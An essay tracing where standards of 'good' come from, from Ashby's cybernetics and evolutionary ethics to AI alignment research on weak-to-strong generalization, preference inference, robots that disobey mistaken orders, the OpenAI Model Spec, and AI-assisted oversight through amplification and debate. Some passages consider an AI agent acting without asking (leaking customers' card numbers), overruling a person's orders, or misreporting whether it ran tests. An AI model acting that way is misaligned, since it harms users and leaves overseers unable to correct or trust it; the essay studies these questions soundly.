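An animal's limits come from what it needs to survive, not from a builder's choice. If its temperature strays too far, the animal dies, whereas a homeostat whose variables leave their limits only moves to its next setting. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made this difference central to their theory of autopoiesis, which describes a living thing as a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts. A cell that stops rebuilding its membrane soon ceases to be a cell, whatever an observer wants from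 it. Some later writers have interpreted autopoiesis in Ashby's terms, but Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, object that the two theories rest on distinct and often incompatible assumptions.

Autopoiesis gives a plausible account of how a criterion could arise inside a system without a designer, but it is less useful for choosing between criteria. A tumour maintains itself, as the patient does, so a doctor needs some other criterion for preferring the patient's survival.

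### Is any organisation good in itself?

In a 1962 paper, Ashby argues that no organisation is good in an absolute sense. Even memory can be a disadvantage to a brain, as he shows with the sewer rat, which normally eats only a little of any unfamiliar food. Ratcatchers leave wholesome food in one place for three days and poison it on the fourth. A rat that remembers the first three days eats its fill and dies, while a rat with no memory still finds the food unfamiliar, eats only a little, and lives.

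Ashby generalises the point in an aphorism reprinted by the Cybernetics Society: "Every piece of wisdom is the worst folly in the opposite environment." In another, he warns that someone with thirty years' practice on English roads would make a bad chauffeur for the President.

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result about search. Their "no free lunch" theorem implies that no search method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. But real problems are not an even sample of all possible ones. The future usually resembles the past, so memory is good in most places where animals live.

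The rat example supports only part of Ashby's claim. Memory helps the rat in one environment and harms it in another, but the criterion in both cases is the rat's survival. The rat's memory is good on the fourth day by the ratcatcher's criterion. The example therefore shows that "good" is relative to a criterion as well as to an environment, but not that all criteria are equally good, which is a separate and much more controversial claim.

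### Can a machine reorganise itself?

In the same paper, Ashby argues that no machine can strictly change its own organisation, by which he means the rule that takes a system from its present state and input to its next state. If the rule seems to change when the system reaches a certain state, the full rule always included that change and has stayed the same. If something outside caused the change, the system did not make it alone. Counting the outside cause as part of the system gives a larger system, which again has one fixed rule.

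Berrisford's *More on self-organisation varieties* (2017) quotes Ashby's conclusion that a machine can appear to reorganise itself only when it is coupled to another machine. The "self" must then include both. This fits the homeostat, whose magnets seem to find a better arrangement although the switches make the changes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* credits the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster with a related argument, that only organisms and their environments taken together organise themselves.

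Samuel's checkers program shows how much the conclusion depends on the definition. The program kept revising the weights it used to score positions, and it got much better at the game. By Ashby's definition its organisation never changed, because the weights were part of its state and the learning procedure was the fixed rule that updated them. Shalizi doubts that most people mean this by self-organisation. Ashby had made the first sustained use of "self-organizing" in print, in a 1947 paper on how a system's organisation can appear to change.

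So the argument is correct, but a machine can still change the criterion it started with. A thermostat with a timer, for example, may lower its target from 20 degrees to 17 every night, while the rule connecting the target to the clock stays the same. A machine could revise much more important criteria in this way, as long as something determines the revisions.

Berrisford gives the example of two tennis players who stop their match, agree on a new rule and play on. He says they have stepped out of the match into a higher-level system to change it. Someone who treated the match and the discussion as a single system would say that this system had changed its own rules. Either way, the players need some reason to prefer the new rule, perhaps that it makes for longer rallies. As Berrisford notes, whatever changes a system from bad to good needs a sense of better and worse.

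### A perfectly regulated room at 350°F

The theory of regulation takes its criterion as given. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, start with the set Z of all possible outcomes and a smaller set G of good ones. If a hunter shoots at a pheasant, G consists of the events in which the shot hits the bird. A regulator is good if it keeps the outcome in G whatever disturbance occurs. The hunter decides what belongs in G, and someone with different aims might choose a different set.

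For their theorem, Conant and Ashby instead count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is as low as possible, a test that does not involve G. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves this always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

The proof starts from a regulator that, in one particular state of the system, sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If A is at least as common overall as B, then choosing A more often and B less often makes the probabilities more unequal, which lowers the entropy. The original regulator therefore did not minimize entropy, and one that does must produce only one outcome for each state of the system. Several responses may produce that outcome, but picking among them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest regulator always uses the same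 one.

Conant and Ashby conclude that the regulator must be a model of the system. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an online guide, finds this misleading, because in some setups a regulator that gives the same response to every state also counts as a model.

Entropy depends only on how likely the outcomes are, not on what they are. The guide repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote an earlier primer on the theorem, of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F (177°C). Its outcomes have almost no entropy, so it passes the entropy test. A thermostat that leaves the room at 20°C half the time and 21°C the other half has one bit of entropy, so it does worse.

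The guide treats low entropy as necessary or desirable, though not sufficient. Even that is doubtful, because a householder may want 20 degrees by day and 17 at night. A thermostat that held the room at 20 degrees throughout would produce lower entropy than that schedule but leave the room too warm at night.

In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, the cybernetician Mick Ashby starts from this ambiguity in the word "good". He calls a regulator "effective" if it regulates well and reserves "good" for one that is also ethical. His ethical regulator theorem lists nine requirements: truth, variety, predictability, purpose, ethics, intelligence, influence, integrity and transparency. Purpose means clearly prioritized goals, and ethics means clearly prioritized values, which override the goals.

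Ethics must be listed separately because a regulator needs goals to be effective but does not need values. Mick Ashby estimates a regulator's effectiveness by multiplying its truth, variety, predictability, intelligence and influence. Ethics appears in the formula only as a subtraction from variety, since an ethical regulator has fewer actions to choose from. He observes that, all else being equal, politicians who lie and cheat have an advantage over those who tell only the truth.

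He proposes that machines should get their values from interchangeable modules based on each country's laws. A self-driving car in Europe would put a person's safety above a cow's, but he suggests that a car crossing into India, where cows are sacred, might need to reverse that order. He accepts that the theorem cannot certify that a set of values is ethical. A module based on the laws of a country that allowed slavery could therefore satisfy the requirement. His theorem is a checklist for designers, and legislators choose the values.

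### Campbell's nested selectors

Legislators also got their criteria from somewhere. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who drew on Ashby's work, explained how such criteria could accumulate. In papers of 1960 and 1974, he described the growth of knowledge as blind variation and selective retention. One process produces variants with no advance information about which will work, and another keeps those that do. Campbell found this pattern at many nested levels, from natural selection through habit and thought to science.

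An inner selector acts in place of an outer one, or "vicariously", as Campbell put it. If animals could test berries only by eating them, many would die from eating poisonous ones. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes can spit out a berry after one bite. Similarly, sight lets an animal detect obstacles without bumping into them, and a hiker can imagine jumping a stream and decide that it is too wide without having to try. Each substitute makes mistakes less harmful and the search faster.

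The inner selectors are products of variation and selection. Animals differed in what tasted bad to them, and those that enjoyed poisonous berries left fewer descendants. In the terms of Ashby's chess player, bitterness is an intermediate criterion and survival is the final one. But for a child learning which hedge to avoid, bitterness is the final criterion, so whether a criterion is final depends on which level of selection we consider.

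Because an inner selector is a proxy, it makes mistakes. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy, and quinine tastes bitter but treats malaria. Natural selection corrects such mistakes only over many generations, and only if they affect how many descendants people leave.

People do not always want the correction. Sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, yet people use contraception to satisfy the desire without reproducing. Anyone who took reproductive success as the true standard would have to regard this as a malfunction, and would expect men to be eager to donate sperm. Many of people's criteria came from natural selection, but hardly anyone decides whether to keep them by how well they promote reproduction.

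### Explaining a criterion and justifying it

Ashby wrote in another aphorism that the goals of a species are what natural selection has driven it to. This explains how people came to have their goals, but not whether those goals are worth having.

Some philosophers think the explanation undermines the goals. Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns that their belief came entirely from the pill should suspend it until they find evidence, even though the belief is true. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments treat moral beliefs as if they came from such a pill. Charles Darwin gave a famous illustration in 1871, writing that if people lived under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

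In 2006, Sharon Street turned this into a dilemma for moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If natural selection had no connection with moral truth, only an extraordinary coincidence could have led people to the right values. A realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truth, but Street argues that there is a simpler explanation. Parents who valued their children's lives left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not children's lives are objectively valuable. Beliefs about lions are different, because believing that a lion was near helped an ancestor only if there was one.

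David Enoch argued in 2010 that if survival is at least somewhat good, it is no coincidence that some human values match moral truths, because natural selection pushed people towards valuing whatever helps them survive. Critics object that Enoch assumes a value in order to defend values, but people also have to rely on their senses to check whether their senses are reliable.

In a related argument, Katia Vavova argued in 2014 that a debunker who assumes nothing about morality can't show that evolution probably led people away from moral truth, because showing this requires some idea of what the truth is. This helps against the most sweeping debunking arguments, but it doesn't protect every moral belief. Someone who thinks that all people matter equally can still suspect that evolution led them to overrate the importance of their own group.

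Other philosophers compare ethics with mathematics. Natural selection may have given people a rough ability to count, but they worked out the theory of prime numbers by reasoning. People might correct their inherited values in the same way. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because mathematicians can check each other's proofs, while moral arguments usually start from premises that somebody rejects.

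Street gives up realism rather than concluding that nothing matters. She holds that things are valuable because of the attitudes of those who value them. On her view, a householder's preference for 20 degrees needs no support beyond the householder's own attitudes, and the same is true of more serious values. The drawback is that intelligent bees who killed their brothers would be making no mistake by their own standards.

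Neither Enoch nor Street derives a justification from natural selection alone. Enoch adds the premise that survival is good, and Street relies on what people already value, however they came to value it. Ashby's answer to the regress therefore explains where the first regulators and their goals came from, but it doesn't justify those goals to someone who doubts them.

### Who declares success?

In practice, people stop asking where the criterion comes from long before they get back to natural selection. Dan Davies, who writes about cybernetics and management, bases an argument about AI on this stopping point. His essay *the legend of john henry's cerebellum* takes from Ashby the idea that everything depends on how efficiently someone can tell good from bad. Davies thinks humans are exceptionally good at this because evolution has optimised the brain for detecting things that are wrong. Campbell's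 account suggests that evolution optimised it for the problems human ancestors faced, such as cheating by their neighbours, and not for finding faults in computer code.

In 2026 Davies argued that there is always a "human in the loop", even when AI agents do all the work. Every task has to end, and someone has to decide whether it has succeeded. If it has not, they adjust something and start again, which is the loop. Davies sees only two ways to make this decision, by one person or by group consensus, and he is not sure that these are really different. Designers can choose where to place the human and how often to ask for a decision, but they cannot remove the human.

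Davies makes an exception for formal proof. Once a proof checker accepts a proof, the search can end without human approval, except in a trivial sense, although someone may still have to confirm that the machine solved the intended problem. The question about factorials that Erdős and his colleagues published shows that this check can matter a great deal. Davies considers mathematics unusual in this respect and warns against expecting the same results in other fields.

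Proof is perhaps less of an exception than Davies suggests. A thermostat also decides thousands of times a year whether the room is warm enough, and nobody approves its decisions. He could reply that a person chose the temperature and will complain if the room is uncomfortable, but a person also chose the statement to be proved. In both cases a human sets the standard beforehand and a machine applies it.

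Davies's argument works best for tasks that somebody has set, because a task succeeds only if it gives someone what they wanted. Nobody sets a task for natural selection, and species survive without anyone judging them a success. The argument also does not show that the person making the final decision decides well. A manager can end the work by accepting an AI agent's report that is wrong.

The decision can also come too late. Software developers usually use "human in the loop" for a person who must approve an action before it does any harm. Suppose an AI agent builds an online shop and opens it to the public without asking its owner. Davies's condition holds, because the owner will eventually judge the result. But if the shop has already published its customers' credit card numbers, the owner will recognise the failure only after the harm is done.

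## Can a machine find a better criterion than the one it was given?

The owner of the online shop never told the AI agent to keep credit card numbers secret. A competent employee would have kept them secret anyway, because employees treat an instruction as evidence of what their employer wants and infer what it leaves out. A machine that could do this would not be limited to the literal criterion it was given. It might protect the card numbers unasked, or cool a bedroom for a baby when its instructions mention only a temperature range. This is the strongest case for thinking that a machine can have better standards, as well as more skill, than the person who gave it its criterion.

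### Students that outdo their teachers

A learner can become more accurate than the examples it learns from. Suppose someone labels thousands of emails as spam or genuine and gets one in ten wrong at random. A program that looks for simple patterns finds none in the random mistakes, so it mostly learns the rule behind the correct labels and may sort new emails better than the person did. But if the person consistently mislabels newsletters as spam, the program will learn that pattern too.

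Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for this effect in language models. They wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. After training the small model (the teacher) on correct answers, they had it label new examples and trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do at best. Their measure was the share of the gap between the teacher and this best performance that the student closed:

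performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a teacher roughly as capable as GPT-2. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's labels, and the figure rose to nearly 80 per cent. They suggest that a large model has already learned a great deal from ordinary text, so the labels need only show it which task to do.

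The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to human values. The students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried working in stages, as Ashby's sociologists might, with each model teaching a somewhat larger one. This helped with chess puzzles but not with predicting preferences.

In many cases, the students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the teachers' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, but Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the experiment may be easier than the real problem. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, and knowledge that no person has may be harder to draw out. Future systems may also be very good at predicting what a person would say, mistakes included, and so may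 copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's.

### When disagreement means improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions, a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it:

error(student) ≤ error(teacher) − disagreement(student, teacher)

Each term is an average squared difference. Suppose a heating system learns from the temperatures that a householder sets at three times of day, and can only learn patterns that rise or fall in a straight line:

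| | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most comfortable temperature | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Householder's setting | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Closest straight line | 19 | 20 | 21 |

The householder's settings are off by 2, 1 and 2 degrees, an average squared error of 3. The system's line differs from those settings by 1, 2 and 1 degrees, an average squared disagreement of 2. By the theorem, the system's average squared error can be at most 3 − 2 = 1. It is exactly 1, because the line is one degree too warm all day.

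The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Each row of the table is a point in space, and the system picks the point nearest to the householder's settings from those that represent straight lines. The comfortable temperatures also form a straight line, so the three points make a right-angled triangle, and the squared lengths of its sides satisfy 1 + 2 = 3.

The theorem assumes that the system finds the best fit exactly and that the set of patterns it can learn is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two patterns in the set is also in the set. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification and relaxed the convexity requirement. Charikar and colleagues showed that the theorem still holds, with some extra error, when the student learns from a limited number of examples or can only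 approximate the truth.

The important condition here is that the student can represent the truth. Suppose the householder had been right, and the most comfortable temperatures really are 20, 18 and 22. The system would receive the same settings, learn the same line and differ from the householder by the same amount, but it would have an error of 2 where the householder had none. The difference is an improvement only if comfort follows a straight line, which the engineer assumed when designing the system.

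Even when the assumption is true, the system keeps any mistake that is consistent with it. The householder in the table sets the heating one degree too high on average, and so does the system. Theoretical bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise imply that the teacher must be fairly good, that its confidence must match its accuracy, and that the student must not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

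A teacher's value therefore depends on which of its errors the student can learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest errors.

Li and Cai also prove that a learner may be unable to tell which case it is in. They construct two worlds where the teachers' answers to every question are the same but the correct answers differ. A learner trained on one teacher's answers does better than that teacher in the first world and worse in the second. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds, so any method without correct labels makes the wrong decision at least half the time in one of them. The learner can tell them apart if someone supplies a limited number of correct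 labels.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to search for better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. On a set of chat preferences, the agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap within five days. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 23 per cent. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on those labels. The correct labels therefore helped to select the training method, although no student trained on them.

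The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the most successful ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full training system, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's knowledge.

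In all these experiments, the student followed a better criterion than the labels it received. The researchers could tell because they had kept the correct answers.

### Obeying an order or inferring its purpose

Outside an experiment, nobody has a list of correct answers about what a person wants, so a machine has to work it out from what the person says and does. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley described this as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down by watching the person, who may also act in ways that help it learn. For instance, a householder who knows the heating system is learning might turn up the dial on a chilly evening instead of reaching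 for a blanket.

In such a game, an order is evidence about the reward, and sometimes the evidence favours doing something else. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when a robot serves a person better by disobeying. In each round of their model, the person gives an order and the robot chooses an action. The person tends to order better actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and the chance that they order action a is proportional to:

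e^(Q(a)/β)

Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, and β measures how erratic their orders are. If β is close to zero, they almost always order the best action, and if β is very large, they order almost at random.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that chooses the best action given all the orders so far does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, provided its model of the person is right. It can still obey, so it departs from an order only when another action looks better on the evidence. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. Any advantage the first robot has comes entirely from disobeying, and in simulations it obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

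Suppose a householder sleeps best at 21 degrees but carelessly orders 19 on one night in five. A heating system that follows each night's order sets the right temperature on 80 per cent of nights. A system designed on the assumption that the householder has one best temperature, and usually orders it, can instead use whichever temperature has been ordered more often. Its choice has a 90 per cent chance of being right after three orders and a nearly 99 per cent chance after 11.

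Now suppose a baby sleeps in the room on three nights in ten, and on those nights the householder wants 19 instead of 21. The householder still orders the wrong temperature one night in five, so the obedient system is still right on 80 per cent of nights. The system that infers a single best temperature receives orders for 21 on 62 per cent of nights, settles on 21, and is right only on the 70 per cent of nights without the baby. If its model included the baby, it could learn a temperature for each situation and would eventually be right almost every night.

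Simulations by Milli and colleagues showed the same pattern. A robot whose model left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient, and in the end it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

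They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether some set of preferences could explain each one. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should go on obeying. This test would not reveal the missing baby, because any single order, whether for 21 or 19, can be explained by a preference for what was ordered. Over many nights the system would record that 38 per cent of the orders were for 19, but its model could account for this by treating the householder as very careless.

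### Telling values from mistakes

A person's choices depend both on what they value and on the mistakes they make, and an observer sees only the result. Suppose a householder sets the bedroom to 21 degrees every night. At least four explanations predict exactly that:

| What the householder values | How they choose | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | They choose what serves their values | Keep the room at 21 |
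| Sound sleep, which is best at 19 | They overestimate how cold the night will feel | Lower the room to 19 |
| Cold | They always choose the opposite of what serves their values | Turn the heating off |
| Nothing at all | They turn the dial to 21 out of habit | Anything |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It models a person's behaviour as the result of their values and a "planner", the process that turns values into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would turn those values into that behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of values.

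Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes an observer who can predict what they will do in every situation. In principle, asking them doesn't help either, because their answers are also behaviour, and someone who always acts against their values might misreport them too.

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They then show that reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged:

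(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The planner −p acts on the opposite of whatever values it receives, so when those values are also reversed, the two minus signs cancel out. A program needs only a few extra characters to add both signs. A householder who loves warmth is therefore almost as simple to describe as one who loves cold but acts against that preference.

An even stranger explanation, which may be among the simplest, gives the person a value of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, so that they never make a mistake. Its program needs little more than a description of their behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, because every explanation has to generate the behaviour. A realistic account must also describe the person's biases in detail, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer than the strange explanations. In one experiment they cite, for example,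 seeing an irrelevant number changed the prices people offered for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so critics can question its use as a measure of simplicity. A language could even be invented in which the realistic account takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this but argue that any reasonable language can briefly express a step as basic as a minus sign. They present their claim about the length of realistic accounts as a conjecture, but the argument about minus signs does not rely on it and is enough to show that simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

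A more practical objection is that people work out each other's values every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, such as what counts as a reasonable choice or an obvious mistake. They call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let a machine learn the rest. Evidence about the brain might also help, because two planners could behave the same but work differently inside. Someone would still have to decide which brain processes count as wanting something and which count as making a mistake.

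The robots in *Should Robots be Obedient?* rely on a normative assumption of this kind, that people order good actions more often than bad ones. Hardly anyone would object to this assumption, and it rules out the contrary householder. But it does not let the machine distinguish a householder who wants 21 degrees from one who would sleep better at 19 but misjudges this every night. For that, the machine needs a further assumption, perhaps that people care more about how well they sleep than about how warm the room feels at bedtime. Many people would accept this, but some would not.

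### Extrapolating values

A machine could try to predict what a person would want after thinking more carefully, instead of inferring values from their present choices. Philosophers' best-known method for improving one's own values is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles and revises either until the two fit together.

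For example, someone may believe that eating pigs is fine, that eating dogs is wrong, and that only an animal's capacity to suffer matters. If pigs suffer as much as dogs do, these beliefs conflict. The person can stop eating pigs, accept eating dogs, or decide that something besides suffering matters.

The criterion for improvement is coherence, and all three changes meet it. The person supplies the starting judgments and how strongly they hold each one, so two people who reason equally well may reach different conclusions. Philosophers supply the demand for coherence and the advice to start from judgments made calmly and with knowledge of the relevant facts. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making a set of prejudices consistent gives nobody a reason to believe them. Defenders of reflective equilibrium answer that a person should also test their beliefs against rival theories and what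 is known about the world, and that any other method would also have to start from some of their judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann mention reflective equilibrium only briefly, as one of several philosophical proposals that remain disputed and are too loosely defined to turn into an algorithm.

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should carry out such a process on behalf of humanity. He called its aim coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act only where the predicted wishes agreed.

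Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who gives him box B ignores his request but gives him what he wants. The rule for improving on Fred's request is truth, since the request rested on a false belief about the box. Fred supplied the wish for a diamond himself.

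The other parts of the proposal use different rules. The condition that people be closer to who they wish to be uses their present ideals as the standard, so a man who wishes he were more ruthless would become more ruthless in the extrapolation. The condition that people develop further together assumes that living and talking together improves values, though groups can also reinforce each other's prejudices. Where people still disagree, the rule is agreement, and the AI would have to decide how much agreement is enough and whose wishes to include.

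Yudkowsky chose these conditions, but to keep his own preferences from being final, he added that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to. This lets people correct his rules, but the AI needs a starting rule to predict what correction they would want, and a different starting rule might lead to a different correction. The order of the steps could matter too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey evidence that changing the order of questions changes how people describe their own values. If an AI predicted how someone would respond to a thousand arguments, the result might depend on which argument came first.

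The objection is much weaker when a change only involves learning facts. Nearly everyone would agree that Fred is better off with box B, and a machine that knows where the diamond is can improve on his request without settling any deep question about values. The objection is stronger when the machine predicts what Fred would want if he no longer cared about diamonds, because the Fred who made the request might regard that change as a loss.

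### Written values where instructions run out

OpenAI faces a practical version of this problem with its chatbots and agents. Its Model Spec publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, the company reorganised this guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It argues that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address.

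OpenAI supplies the criterion here. It writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers building products on the models can direct them within those boundaries, and users can direct them within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on extrapolation, which says the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. If a user asks it to send an angry email that they may later regret, it can point this out and help them reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

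Under this rule, a prediction about someone's better judgment is a reason for the model to consult them, but their actual decision remains the criterion. A heating system would alert the householder that the baby sleeps badly at 21 degrees and offer to lower the temperature. The system would lose some of the benefit that Milli and colleagues found in overruling mistakes, because a householder who answers carelessly gets the wrong temperature. In return, the householder can correct the system when its model omits something important.

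Asking is harder when an agent works through the night and makes hundreds of small decisions. It then has to act on some of its guesses, and the five values may conflict, as honesty and care can when someone about to leave for a funeral asks whether their eulogy is any good. Mowshowitz notes that such conflicts are common and complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. Where the written guidance does not settle how to weigh two values, the model's training determines the balance, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended it.

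OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully meet the new Model Spec and is exploring training methods to help them absorb its principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

The passage Mowshowitz quotes extends the same approach to OpenAI's instructions, including those in the Spec. A model that finds a rule working against the rule's purpose can therefore raise the problem and propose a better rule, but OpenAI decides whether to adopt it.

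## Does AI assistance make human overseers better judges?

If people keep the final decision about a model's rules and its work, they have to be able to judge both. This gets harder as AI systems produce longer reports, larger programs and arguments in fields their overseers have never studied. Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, uses AI to help people evaluate AI. One system does a task, and the same system or another one points out flaws in the result, breaks it into smaller parts, or argues for and against it. A person then accepts or rejects the result.

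When a human overseer chooses among an AI's outputs, the two form an intelligence amplifier in Ashby's sense, with the AI as the generator and the person as the selector. Ashby's chess player had a reliable selector because the rules of chess determine who has won. A human overseer makes mistakes, so the AI also has to help the overseer choose well.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. It works in rounds:

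1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of an AI model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the hard question.
4. Developers train the model to give the combined answer straight away.
5. The person starts again with the improved model, which can now handle harder sub-questions.

Suppose a model can summarise one page, and a person can merge two summaries into one. In the first round, they work together to summarise two pages, and the model then learns to do this alone. In the second round they summarise four pages, and in the tenth they summarise 1,024, although the person never has to read more than two summaries at a time.

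The standard for the final summary comes from how the person splits questions and merges answers, because the method uses no external reward function. If the person always drops the costs of a project when merging two summaries, the model will learn to drop them from summaries of any length.

Iterated amplification assumes that a person can split a hard question without losing what matters, and that small mistakes do not accumulate. Summarising 1,024 pages by merging summaries in pairs takes 1,023 merges. If each merge has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that they all go right is about 1 in 29,000. Many of the mistakes would be harmless, but the person has no easy way to find the harmful ones.

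Christiano and colleagues tested their method on algorithmic problems. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a related method with people. GPT-5-mini divided each question into parts and answered them, people answered the parts it was unsure about, and the model combined the results. A final answer counted as correct if it matched the source dataset's answer key.

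The method raised people's accuracy on the questions where the model had been least confident. The gain was 25 percentage points for questions about long passages, 18 for the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and 10 for a fact-finding test. Each figure comes from about 30 questions or fewer. On three datasets about deception, the method brought no improvement.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the model split the task into questions about the conversation's subject and left out whether the AI in it was being deceptive. For example, an overseer might want to know whether an AI agent ran the tests it reports. Splitting the job into "Is the code correct?" and "Is the report clear?" would miss this, even if both answers were right.

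### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes a contest between AI systems. In the simplest version, two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements, and a human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. Developers train both systems to win.

Suppose a householder asks two AI systems whether a heat pump would be cheaper to run than a gas boiler. One says yes and presents a long calculation. The other replies that the calculation uses last year's electricity price. The householder could not have checked the whole calculation, but the debate has narrowed the question to the price, which is easy to look up.

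Chess shows how far this might go. Someone who knows only the rules cannot tell who is winning in a complicated position. But if two grandmasters disagree about it, they can play the game out, and the beginner can see who gets checkmated. The beginner sees only one of the many ways the game could have gone, but it is good evidence because each grandmaster was looking for the best moves for their own side. If one of them plays badly, the result is much weaker evidence about the position.

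*AI safety via debate* relies on the hope that both systems will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the debate game. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The hope is justified only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

The verdict also depends on the judge. One suggested instruction is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." A statement's usefulness depends on what the judge wants, even though its truth does not. For example, a householder who cares about noise may find a true point about running costs useless.

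*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debate mathematically and suggests treating the judge as a fixed part of the game rather than as a player. The debaters adapt to the judge, who does not adapt in return. If the judge tends to believe whoever sounds more confident, training will favour systems that sound confident.

Some versions of debate give the judge more protection. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. This makes it harder for a debater to make a vague claim and decide later what it meant.

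### Do people side with the truth?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people in five experiments. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. A judgment was correct if it picked the true statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three short turns. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

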